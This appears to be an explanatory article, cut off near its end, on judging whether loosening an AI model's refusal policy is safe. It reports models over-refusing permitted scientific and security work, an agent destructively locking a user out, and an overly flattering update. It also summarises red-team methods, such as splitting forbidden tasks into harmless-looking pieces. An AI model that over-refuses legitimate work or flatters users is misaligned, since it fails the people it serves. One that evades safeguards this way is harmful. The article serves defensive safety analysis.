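# Assessing safety before loosening a deployed AI model's refusal policy

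## What does loosening a refusal policy change, and why do it?

A refusal policy is the set of rules, written or trained in, that determine which requests an AI model declines, answers in part or passes to another model. Every company that runs a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has one in some form. The policy keeps the model from helping with weapons, fraud or self-harm, but it also blocks many people who wanted no such help. Developers therefore revise it, often while millions of people are using the model. Loosening the policy means making the model answer some requests it used to decline. Whether the change is safe depends on who sends the newly allowed requests and what they do with the answers.

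### Where a refusal comes from

A refusal can come from the written policy, the model's training, its standing instructions, a separate filter or the limits on who may use the model. These layers differ a good deal in how quickly, precisely and reversibly a developer can change them.

The written policy is the quickest layer to change and can draw very fine distinctions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests) gives an example. Fable 5.1 may look for security holes in source code but not in compiled programs, because people who have only the compiled program are more often attackers. Changes to the written policy are also easy to reverse, but they have no effect until someone implements them in the other layers.

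Training is the slowest layer to change and the hardest to target precisely. Developers show a model harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model also learns to refuse requests that share only the harmless parts. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on small open models in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They removed the harm from harmful training requests, so that breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became retrieving documents from a cabinet legally. One model refused under 4% of these harmless versions before safety training, and 71% after training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers. In another run, the model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. When the team replaced the roughly 22,000 ordinary examples in the mixture with 248 built from the harmless versions, refusals of the maths problems fell to 1%. However, the share of harmful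 requests that got past the model on one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. To undo a retraining, a developer has to bring back the old model and lose any other improvements in the new one.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. The developer can edit it, or undo an edit, in minutes. When tests of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed some worse responses to users talking about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer site, and left the training fix for future models. The edit affects only the product that uses that prompt, so companies that build directly on the model do not get it.

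Safety classifiers are smaller models that check requests or answers and block or reroute some of them. Rerouting to a less capable model is called a fallback. A developer can change the score at which a classifier fires almost immediately, but teaching it a new boundary takes longer. Anthropic spent several weeks on new rules, new training data and retraining for one biology classifier, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The developer can easily go back to the old classifier without changing the main model. Classifiers usually have a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the developer blocks to miss fewer harmful ones.

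Access limits depend on who the user is rather than what they request. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but only vetted individuals and organisations get Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and security. The developer can withdraw one customer's access without affecting the others. However, vetting is slow for people who need access. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer angrily describes how Claude stopped them from fixing security problems in their own product. The exemption programme required an identity document and several business days.

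Outsiders often cannot tell which layer blocked their request. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) collected 2,223 refusals from four Claude models on biology prompts and found that all but five cited safety policy, using a few stock phrases. They interpret this as a sign of a filter rather than case-by-case judgement. If they are right, retraining the model would do little for those users. Reversing a change at any layer also does not recall answers that people have already received.

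### Two error rates

A refusal policy can fail in two ways. Over-refusal is declining a request that the developer's own policy would allow. Harmful compliance is answering a request that the policy says should be declined. Each is a rate with its own denominator:

- over-refusal rate = permitted requests declined ÷ all permitted requests
- harmful compliance rate = harmful requests answered ÷ all harmful requests

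In October, Anthropic (2026) published figures on its Transparency Hub that show both. The company tested two versions of its small model, Claude Haiku, on 61 security requests that break its rules and 61 sensitive ones that its rules permit. It ran each request ten times, for 610 attempts of each kind. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and treat any response to a permitted request that fell short of assistance as a refusal.

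| | Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered | Harmful compliance | Permitted, answered | Permitted, declined | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 406 | 204 | 204 ÷ 610 = 33.4% | 541 | 69 | 69 ÷ 610 = 11.3% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 514 | 96 | 96 ÷ 610 = 15.7% | 603 | 7 | 7 ÷ 610 = 1.1% |

Test sets like this one contain equal numbers of harmful and permitted requests, but real traffic does not. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of every 100,000 security requests are harmful. At Haiku 5.5's rates, the model would refuse about 840 of the harmful requests and answer about 160. It would also refuse about 1,140 of the 99,000 permitted requests, so most of its refusals would be mistakes even with an over-refusal rate near 1%.

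A change in the written policy complicates the comparison because it changes which requests each error rate is calculated over. Declining to search source code for security holes was correct under the rules for Fable 5 but is an over-refusal under the rules for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% fall in false positives from its security safeguards and attributes part of it to the new permission. To measure the effect of loosening a policy, a developer has to score the old and new model versions against the same labels.

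Between models, a lower rate of one error does not always mean a higher rate of the other. Haiku 5.5 improved on both, and *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two errors across 72 models (a rank correlation of −0.10). Other comparisons do show a trade-off. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refuses more. Among the four models tested in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025), those that declined fewer safe prompts also tended to decline fewer unsafe ones.

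The trade-off is easier to see when a developer adds or removes a safeguard around a single model. Anthropic reported that, without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response to 5.33% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the claude.ai prompt, harmful responses fell to 0.47% and refusals of harmless requests rose to 0.34%. By contrast, *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that one add-on defence caused Google's Gemma model to refuse more than half of a set of safe but ambiguous prompts. Loosening an existing model usually has the opposite effect to adding a safeguard, so it is reasonable to expect a rise in harmful compliance until tests show otherwise.

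### What refusals cost, and to whom

The best measurements of over-refusal concern scientists and security workers. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 protein-design tasks about ordinary human proteins and gave each to 19 models five times. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of these attempts. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, refused 76.6%, while xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 3.0%. Both Claude versions refused all the matching tasks about toxins and dangerous pathogens, so the later model's extra refusals added no protection there. However, the benchmark's designers decided what counts as benign, and a developer may have meant to block some of this work as part of its safety margin. Whether intended or not, one refusal ends a researcher's whole run in an automated chain of design steps.

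In security, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how models responded to 2,390 legitimate requests from a US student contest in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of all requests and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, against 11.6% of the rest, perhaps because attackers so often make the same claim. The models date from 2024, and the count includes vague answers as well as flat refusals, so the figures are better evidence of a general pattern than of how today's products behave. Complaints about such refusals are still current, though. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) uses its title phrase for how restrictive models hinder security teams in the middle of an incident.

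Patients seem to meet few outright refusals. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, recorded a refusal rate of 0.06% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.44% for the older GPT-4o, though GPT-4o reached 2% in Zulu. Classifiers are a more likely obstacle than the model itself. Before the August 2026 change, people who asked Fable 5 to interpret a lab result or explain school biology often got the fallback model. Writers run into refusals of fiction. Yuan and colleagues gave four models role-play prompts, including one that asked an imaginary mage about killing with dream magic. One model flatly refused 37% of the prompts, another refused 49%, and a third refused none.

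Companies also have a commercial reason to loosen refusals, because a user who meets one can take the request to a competitor. OpenAI cited user feedback about needless refusals when it released *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026). In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would relax most of the restrictions brought in over mental health, and would later allow erotica for verified adults. He conceded that the restrictions had made the product "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* noted that the move could help the company sell subscriptions. Commercial pressure is not always enough, though. In September 2026, after repeated delays, the adult mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

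### Frequent benefits, rare harms

These costs make a real case for loosening. They also make it easy to loosen too far, because the two sides of the account do not reach the developer in the same way. Let a change let through *B* harmless requests, each worth *b* to its sender, and *H* harmful ones, each doing damage *h* to somebody. The change is worth making if

*B* × *b* > *H* × *h*.

The developer can estimate the left side within days from logs, ratings and a drop in complaints. On the right side, *H* is small and hard to count, and *h* may occur months later and affect someone who has never used the product. If, for illustration, there were 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, and the change saved ten minutes on each harmless request, the benefit per harmful request would be about 1,700 hours, or roughly one person's working year. One stolen database or one death would outweigh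 that, and the developer might never see in its data that the change caused it.

A model's answers can also look harmless even when they contribute to harmful use. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, split forbidden tasks into pieces that were each permissible, such as a bug fix or an explanation of a type of flaw. In four sessions the testers got a working exploit, though only with the help of a second, weaker model that supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well on their own, so the added danger may be slight. But a monitor reading Fable 5.1's side of those conversations would have seen mostly ordinary programming.

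A newly allowed medical answer can be harmful even when the question is innocent. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, describe a study that used physicians' judgements on 100 clinical cases to evaluate medical advice from leading models. Depending on the model, between 8.9% and 24.5% of the advice had the potential for severe harm. These figures measure potential harm, not injuries to real patients.

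The opposing argument is that the old policy isn't safe either. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can use models without safeguards while defenders mostly cannot, so refusals may weaken the defenders they are supposed to protect. Some refusals also do damage directly. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) lists cases in which an AI agent locked a person out of their own system, or in which a safeguard reacted to an attacker's hidden text by switching to a weaker model that was easier to fool. *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (simeon_c, 2026) attributes one such lockout to strong guardrails against misuse, though this is an untested interpretation of a single incident. Even so, a developer that delays a sound loosening prolongs the harms of refusal, and an assessment that counts only the harms of answering will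 always favour delay.

The weight of this argument depends on what people do after a refusal. If an attacker can get the same help from another model in a minute, the refusal prevents little and mostly burdens honest users. If the help exists nowhere else, the refusal hinders the attacker far more, and an honest user may still get a decent answer from a fallback. Anthropic cited this second case when it launched Fable 5 and blocked almost all biology requests, because its tests indicated that the model could give a weapons-maker abilities not available elsewhere. The student defenders in the security contest were much closer to the first case.

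## What will the new policy allow, and to whom?

An assessment starts by listing each kind of request that the old version declined and the new version will answer, because whether the same help is available elsewhere depends on the request. For each kind, the list should include who is likely to send it and what harm an answer could add beyond the help those people can already get. Without this list, a developer knows that refusals will fall but not which ones, and has little idea what to test.

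### Listing the newly allowed requests

The written policy gives an initial answer to what the model may do and for whom. When Anthropic decided to let Fable 5.1 search source code for security holes, it also set out what the model still may not do. For example, Anthropic still redirects requests for exploits or penetration tests to its Opus models.

A model's behaviour does not follow the policy exactly, though. The small models that Xue and colleagues trained to refuse harmful requests also began to refuse school maths problems, and training a model to refuse less may likewise lead it to answer requests that nobody meant to allow. The developer therefore needs a second list of what the change allows, made by running the old and new versions of the model on the same requests and collecting those that only the new version answers. Any items on this list that are missing from the policy deserve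 the closest look, because nobody decided to allow them.

The people sending the requests are harder to identify. A question about a poison may come from a nurse, a novelist, a frightened parent or, very rarely, someone planning to poison a person, and the model usually cannot distinguish between them. The developer has to use past conversations, account types and outside statistics to estimate what share of requests comes from each group. It should record how rough this estimate is, since the whole assessment may depend on it.

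A developer can estimate the added harm by giving the same task to weaker models. Anthropic did this in June 2026, after the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), three less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not exposed any special capability. It had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but the comparison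 is sound and other laboratories could repeat it.

In the same post Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak (a technique for getting past safeguards) on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily others can find it

The scheme also suits newly allowed requests, but once a developer permits a request, nobody needs to find a trick or retry a prompt. The last criterion is therefore at its worst from the start, and the third usually is too, so the case for permitting the request depends on the first two.

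Comparison with existing tools has its own weaknesses. If every developer uses its competitors' models as the baseline, each can loosen its policy a little and truthfully report that it added almost nothing, while the help available to an attacker keeps growing. The comparison also works poorly for self-harm, though it works for attacks that require scarce knowledge. Facts about self-harm are often easy to find, and the danger lies in a person getting a quick, tailored answer at a bad moment. For self-harm, the developer should compare the answer with what the person would have got from a refusal, such as a crisis line number.

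### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

A developer can make a safety classifier block fewer harmless requests in two ways. It can raise the threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks a request, but this also lets more harmful requests through. Or it can improve the classifier's discrimination, its ability to tell harmless requests from harmful ones, which can reduce both the harmless requests blocked and the harmful ones let through.

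A simple model shows how much the difference matters. Suppose the classifier gives every request a danger score. The scores of harmless requests form a bell curve around 0, and those of harmful requests form one around *d*, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier blocks everything above the threshold *t*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then

- harmless requests blocked = 1 − Φ(*t*)
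- harmful requests missed = Φ(*t* − *d*)

A larger *d* means better discrimination. The table compares three ways of loosening a very cautious setting that blocks half of all harmless requests.

| Setting | *d* | *t* | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious start | 2 | 0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 2 | 1.44 | 7.5% | 28.8% |
| Better classifier, higher threshold | 3 | 1.44 | 7.5% | 5.9% |
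| Much better classifier, higher threshold | 4 | 1.44 | 7.5% | 0.5% |

In all three cases the classifier blocks 85% fewer harmless requests, and honest users could not tell the cases apart. But the share of harmful requests it misses ranges from less than a quarter of the original figure to about twelve times that figure. A model like this does not give reliable estimates of actual error rates, because real scores do not form bell curves and attackers reword their requests to lower the score. It does show why developers cannot judge safety from a fall in refusals, however large, without also measuring the share of harmful requests that the same classifier misses.

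### The August 2026 change to Fable 5

Anthropic's revision of the biology safeguards on Fable 5 is the best-documented recent case. The company released the model on 9 June 2026 with deliberately conservative safeguards on several subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that they were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That average covered all users, most of whom were presumably not asking about biology, where the company blocked almost everything.

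The block worked differently depending on how people reached the model. Anthropic's own apps sent flagged questions to Claude Opus 4.8, and later to Opus 5 instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that API customers got a refusal unless they had switched on a fallback. Users could see these blocks, unlike the hidden limits on AI development work for which Anthropic apologised, as Fortune (2026) reported.

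Anthropic blocked so much partly because of the weapons risk and partly because dangerous biology is hard to distinguish from ordinary biology. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom. A malicious user can present a dangerous task as research of this kind. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people with no interest in biology.

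The company therefore launched with a very wide safety margin and got the complaints it expected. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes sessions that stopped mid-task and a running joke that the model would not explain where babies come from.

Anthropic then revised the classifier in four steps:

1. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described the harmless uses in detail.
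2. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules.
3. It produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.
4. It checked that the new classifier still fired on harmful content and on professional research with both good and bad uses, and that it let more harmless requests through.

In early August the company announced that, in its testing, biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% across its products. The newly allowed requests were mostly everyday ones: interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology for a course. Health professionals could also get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model remained unusable for professional biology and drug development. Everyone with access to Fable 5 got the change without having to prove anything about themselves.

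The list of newly allowed requests is good. The permitted uses are specific, most of them resemble what a textbook or a doctor's leaflet already provides, and Anthropic set the riskiest subjects apart. There is much less evidence about errors. Anthropic said that the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" on the content it is supposed to catch, but gave no figure for the harmful requests it misses, before or after the change. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the classifier getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says it now makes finer distinctions, but the company's diagram also shows the boundary moving into the old safety margin, and both probably happened. Narrowing the margin should let some harmful requests through unless the better classifier makes up for it.

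The 85% figure also needs care because Anthropic has used it for two different measures. In August it applied the figure to biology-related fallbacks in general. In September it described the same improvement as safeguards firing 85% less often on *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose 60 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch involved harmless elementary questions. On the August wording, 15 fallbacks would remain. On the September wording, 51 of the 60 would disappear and, if nothing else changed, 49 of the 100 would remain. The difference matters to a safety assessor because the August wording implies that no more than 15 in 100 of the original blocks were on content the classifier still catches.

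After the Amazon report, Anthropic tightened its safeguards instead of loosening them. It trained a new security classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It admitted that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging, but did not say how much more. An assessor needs figures for both the error a change is meant to reduce and the error it might increase, and for each of these changes the company published only the first.

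### A change for adults only

Some changes apply only to certain people, so the assessment also has to cover how those people are identified. One example is OpenAI's planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which Altman promised in October 2025 would offer erotica to verified adults. The company had already relaxed its written rules that February to allow erotic writing in appropriate contexts. According to *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI said it was building a system to predict whether a user was over 18. Users whose age was uncertain would get the under-18 version, which adults could leave by proving their age. Critics doubted that this would keep children out, and the investor Mark Cuban predicted that parents would not trust it.

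OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing and AI also opposed the plan unanimously when the company briefed it in January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Members argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent, and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead.

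The two objections call for different evidence. Emotional dependence is a possible harm to the adults for whom OpenAI designed the feature, so a perfect age check would do nothing about it. Access by minors is a failure of the check itself, and here there was a number. The age predictor had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week, that comes to

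0.12 × 100 million = 12 million minors a week.

This is the number of teenagers who could have had access, and many of them would never have asked for erotica. If 1% did, that would still be 120,000 teenagers. When a classifier judges single requests, each error affects only one request. But a teenager whom the age predictor takes for an adult may stay misclassified for weeks, with every age-based restriction lifted at once.

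The 12% figure comes from one stage of development, and OpenAI may have improved on it since. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports the company's reply that its predictor performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. Age prediction also involves the trade-off described above. OpenAI could catch more minors by treating more uncertain users as under 18, but if ChatGPT has about 900 million adult users a week, each extra 1% of adults misclassified would require 9 million people to prove their age or accept the teenage version.

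The plan covered only text, with no erotic images, voice or video. Even so, OpenAI was reportedly struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of abuse. It had intended to launch in the first quarter of 2026 but postponed more than once, and in early March it said that other work had priority. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the retreat to pressure from the three groups in its title. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI wanted to wait for long-term research. A Crítica reported that the existing restrictions on erotica still applied in September 2026.

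### Does the gate work?

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of study features and stricter safeguards for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to users aged 13 to 17. The launch gave outsiders a chance to test the company's age gate. Common Sense Media, an American group that assesses media for children, had already been testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts and repeated the tests after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), rates the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s.

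ChatGPT's age check performed poorly in the tests that Fowler (2026) describes in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Testers posed as teenagers on accounts registered to adults and, over a week, sent about 1,000 prompts that hinted at their age, such as by mentioning puberty or middle-school homework. No account switched to the teen version. The testers then wrote that they were 13, and the chatbot acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts still counted as adult. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual role-play on accounts that had the teen version, as promised, so the weak point was identifying which users should have it.

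The test does not give an error rate comparable to the 12%. OpenAI's predictor uses signals such as account age and the hours when the user is active, and adult testers using new accounts may not have produced the same signals as real teenagers. But leaving an account in the adult version after its user has repeatedly claimed to be 13 is hard to reconcile with the promise that doubtful cases would get the safer version.

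Common Sense Media also looked at answers to teenagers in distress. Three child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of those cases before the launch and 23% after it. Referrals to a specific professional fell from 68% to 58%, though the new version more often encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult. Parents who had linked their accounts to a teenager's were supposed to get alerts about dangerous conversations. Testers ran conversations of up to an hour with explicit signs of crisis on more than a dozen new accounts, and no alert arrived. Four alerts did arrive from accounts with weeks of such conversations.

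OpenAI disputed the findings, telling the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). Alerts require the accounts to have been linked for about three hours, but OpenAI added this condition to its help pages only after seeing the draft report. Common Sense Media replied that some of its test accounts had been linked for longer. OpenAI's objection weakens the finding on alerts but doesn't affect the age gate or hotline figures. However, the two rounds of tests behind the hotline figures took place weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model could explain the fall just as well as the new mode. Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other technology companies, which makes a bias against OpenAI less likely but is a reason to want a second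 tester.

A developer planning to loosen rules for adults should test the age check separately from the content rules, using accounts whose owners have given a false age. A stricter mode for teenagers does not protect those who are treated as adults.

### Verified professionals

Programmes for professionals require users to supply evidence of who they are before getting access, rather than inferring it from their behaviour. Anthropic runs two, the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed both as routes to the version of its top model with looser safeguards. After the August change, Fable 5 answers everyone's schoolbook questions, but professional drug research has to wait for verified access, which Anthropic plans to provide through the life sciences programme.

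The checks a developer makes on applicants matter more than whether it has an application form. In 2025 Anthropic described a manual review of each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security. The review covers security because someone who steals a verified customer's password also gets the looser model. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and considers their governance and biosafety controls. Neither developer has published how often it gives access to the wrong person despite such checks.

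An age predictor tends to let in people it should keep out, because it sorts hundreds of millions of people who never applied for access, and even a small percentage error admits many of the wrong ones. A verification programme deals with far fewer people, all of them known applicants, so it usually fails by excluding people with a good reason to be there. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September 2026, only a set of US organisations could use it. Such exclusions mostly affect small laboratories, independent researchers and people in other countries. However, they let the developer know who received the newly allowed answers and investigate suspicious cases. For requests that could help someone make a weapon, that benefit seems to justify the exclusions.

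Verifying users' credentials would not work for most consumer questions. People will not submit documents and wait several days to ask whether a child has taken too much medicine. Credentials also could not show which users are at risk, since a nurse or a parent may be in crisis too.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI company's chatbot handles 20 million conversations a week, and in 20,000 of them someone asks about the risks of a medicine overdose. The current version refuses 60% of these questions. The company thinks this is far too many, because most of the people asking are parents, carers, students and patients who want to avoid an accident. Its new version would refuse 10%. The company also estimates that 2% of the questions, or 400 a week, come from people in crisis who may be thinking of harming themselves.

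If both versions refuse everyone at the same rate, the weekly figures are as follows.

| | People in crisis | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 400 | 19,600 | 20,000 |
| Answered by the old version | 160 | 7,840 | 8,000 |
| Answered by the new version | 360 | 17,640 | 18,000 |
| Newly answered | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The change would produce 10,000 more answers a week, 200 of them to people in crisis. Those 200 are one in every 100,000 of the chatbot's conversations, so any resulting harm would be very hard to detect statistically. Not all 200 answers would lead to injury, since some of these people would have found the same facts in a leaflet, and a careful answer that takes their state seriously might help them more than a flat refusal. Some of the other 9,800 answers may prevent a poisoning.

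The table's least certain assumption is that people in crisis are refused at the same rate as everyone else. Suppose the old version was good at noticing distress and refused 90% of people in crisis, answering only 40 of them. A new version that refused everyone at 10% would answer 320 more. If instead both versions refused people in crisis 60% of the time, and the new one relaxed only for everyone else, it would answer no more people in crisis than before. In both cases, the company would see overall refusals fall from 60% to 10%. To tell the cases apart, it has to test both versions on questions that show signs of crisis and count those refusals separately.

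## How is the looser version tested before release?

Before release, a developer can run an offline test, which gives the old and new versions the same fixed set of prompts and compares their answers. Because the prompts are fixed and there are no live users, the developer can repeat the test easily and include requests that are too rare or too dangerous to study in real traffic. Several common mistakes in such tests make the new version look safer than it is.

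### Running the comparison

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Collect prompts that the new policy says the model should answer and prompts that it should decline, covering every kind of newly allowed request.
2. Run both versions on every prompt several times, with the same system prompt and settings.
3. Grade each answer without showing the grader which version wrote it.
4. Have people re-grade a sample.
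5. Count the prompts on which the versions differ, separately by topic, language and length of conversation.

The test can find only the faults that somebody thought to look for, which is how an overly flattering update to GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's users in 2025. The results also depend on how the prompts are worded. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built about 10,000 prompts by paraphrasing 2,000 harmless requests that sound risky, and found that models often answered one wording and refused another. Mistral 7B refused 4.7% of the prompts and GPT-4o mini 3.8%. But by the team's measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals clashed strongly with its answers to similar prompts, against 6% of GPT-4o mini's. A developer should therefore test several wordings of each request. Because results for different wordings of the same request aren't independent,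 the developer should base the margin of error on the number of requests rather than the number of wordings.

A grader, usually another language model, then labels each answer. At a minimum, the labels should separate full refusals, partial answers, safe answers and harmful answers. For example, OpenAI published two replies to a user who wanted trajectory calculations for long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant declined to help with hitting a real target but then explained the physics. GPT-5.3 Instant asked about the bow and the distance and started calculating. If the only labels were "refused" and "answered", a grader could give GPT-5.2 Instant's reply either one.

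OpenAI's main safety score is the share of answers that contain nothing its policy forbids. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 1.000. A developer can use this score to detect a rise in harmful compliance, but needs a separate set of permitted prompts to find out whether over-refusal has fallen.

### Checking the graders

Test results can depend heavily on which model grades the answers. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a May 2026 audit of 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), used two language models to grade about 7.1 million answers. The graders' estimates of how often each model refused harmless prompts were almost perfectly correlated (0.990), but their estimates of how often it gave harmful answers were only weakly correlated (0.356). For Llama 3.1 8B, one grader put harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%.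 The graders differed mostly over answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help. A looser policy is likely to produce more of these answers, so graders may be least reliable on the answers the developer most needs to check.

When graders disagree about an answer, more than one person has to settle it. One of the two researchers re-graded 50 such answers and agreed with one grader on 47 and with the other on 41. Those figures add up to more than 50, so the check presumably counted some different labels, such as a refusal and a safe answer, as matching. Experts also disagree with each other. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 answers about serious mental health situations agreed between 71% and 77% of the time, so a developer can hardly expect an automated grader to do much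 better.

Grading errors tend to hide a worsening. Suppose a grader catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and does so equally for both versions. Then

measured rise in failures = (0.80 − 0.05) × true rise,

and a true rise of 2 percentage points looks like 1.5. If the new version also writes its harmful answers in a different style, perhaps with fewer disclaimers, the error could go in either direction.

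Developers also have a reason to look harder at bad results than at good ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for the previous model. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy permits. The correction was legitimate, but a developer that re-examines only the scores that fell will miss any errors that inflate the new version's scores. The sample for human review should include passes and failures, drawn at random from both versions.

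### Breaking down the results

An overall score can hide much worse results for one group. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in a test about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Airavata, a small Indian model, gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the toxic prompts in the same test and to 9.0% of those about mental disability. All the prompts were in English, although several of the models were designed mainly for other languages, so the audit could not show whether their safeguards work in those languages.

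Breaking the results down further leaves fewer prompts in each group. If a developer spreads 2,000 prompts evenly over ten topics and ten languages, each combination gets 20. About one comparison in 20 will also look statistically significant by chance. The developer should choose the few groups that matter most in advance, such as self-harm questions in each major language, and write enough prompts for each.

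### Simulating long conversations

Most test prompts are single messages, but some harms develop only over many. A question about the dangerous dose of a medicine sounds ordinary on its own, but not if the person wrote an hour earlier that they could not go on. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes this problem and notes that the warning signs may be in a separate, earlier conversation. Emotional dependence on a chatbot also builds up over time, and each reply may look fine on its own.

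Testers can give the model a long transcript and grade its next reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the company's hard cases are typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. This kind of test shows whether the new version can recover from another model's mistakes, but not whether it would have made them itself, because the user in the transcript is responding to the old model.

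In tests with simulated users, a second language model plays a person in difficulty and responds to each reply, so the conversation can take a different course with each version. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in late February, mentioned new tests of this type, and OpenAI reported results for GPT-5.3 Instant a few days later. The simulations covered mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, with users meant to be realistic but adversarial. OpenAI graded all of the model's replies, not only the last.

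OpenAI published the share of GPT-5.3 Instant's replies that broke no rule, but that isn't enough to work out how many conversations went wrong. The model scored 0.985 on mental health, so 1.5% of its replies in that category broke a rule. If those replies were scattered at random, about 26% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one. If they were concentrated in a few conversations, those would go badly wrong and the rest would be fine. A developer should also count the conversations that contain any rule-breaking reply and record when the first one occurs.

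Tests with simulated users are limited because a language model may imitate distress poorly, and because a reply can follow every rule without helping. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi similarly complains that OpenAI's mental health measures record only whether the model broke the policy.

### Does refusing less mean more harm?

Al Hasan and Biswas also examined whether models that refuse more harmless prompts answer fewer harmful ones. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts near the boundary between safe and unsafe, they found a correlation of −0.032 between the two error rates, which is practically zero. Individual models varied widely:

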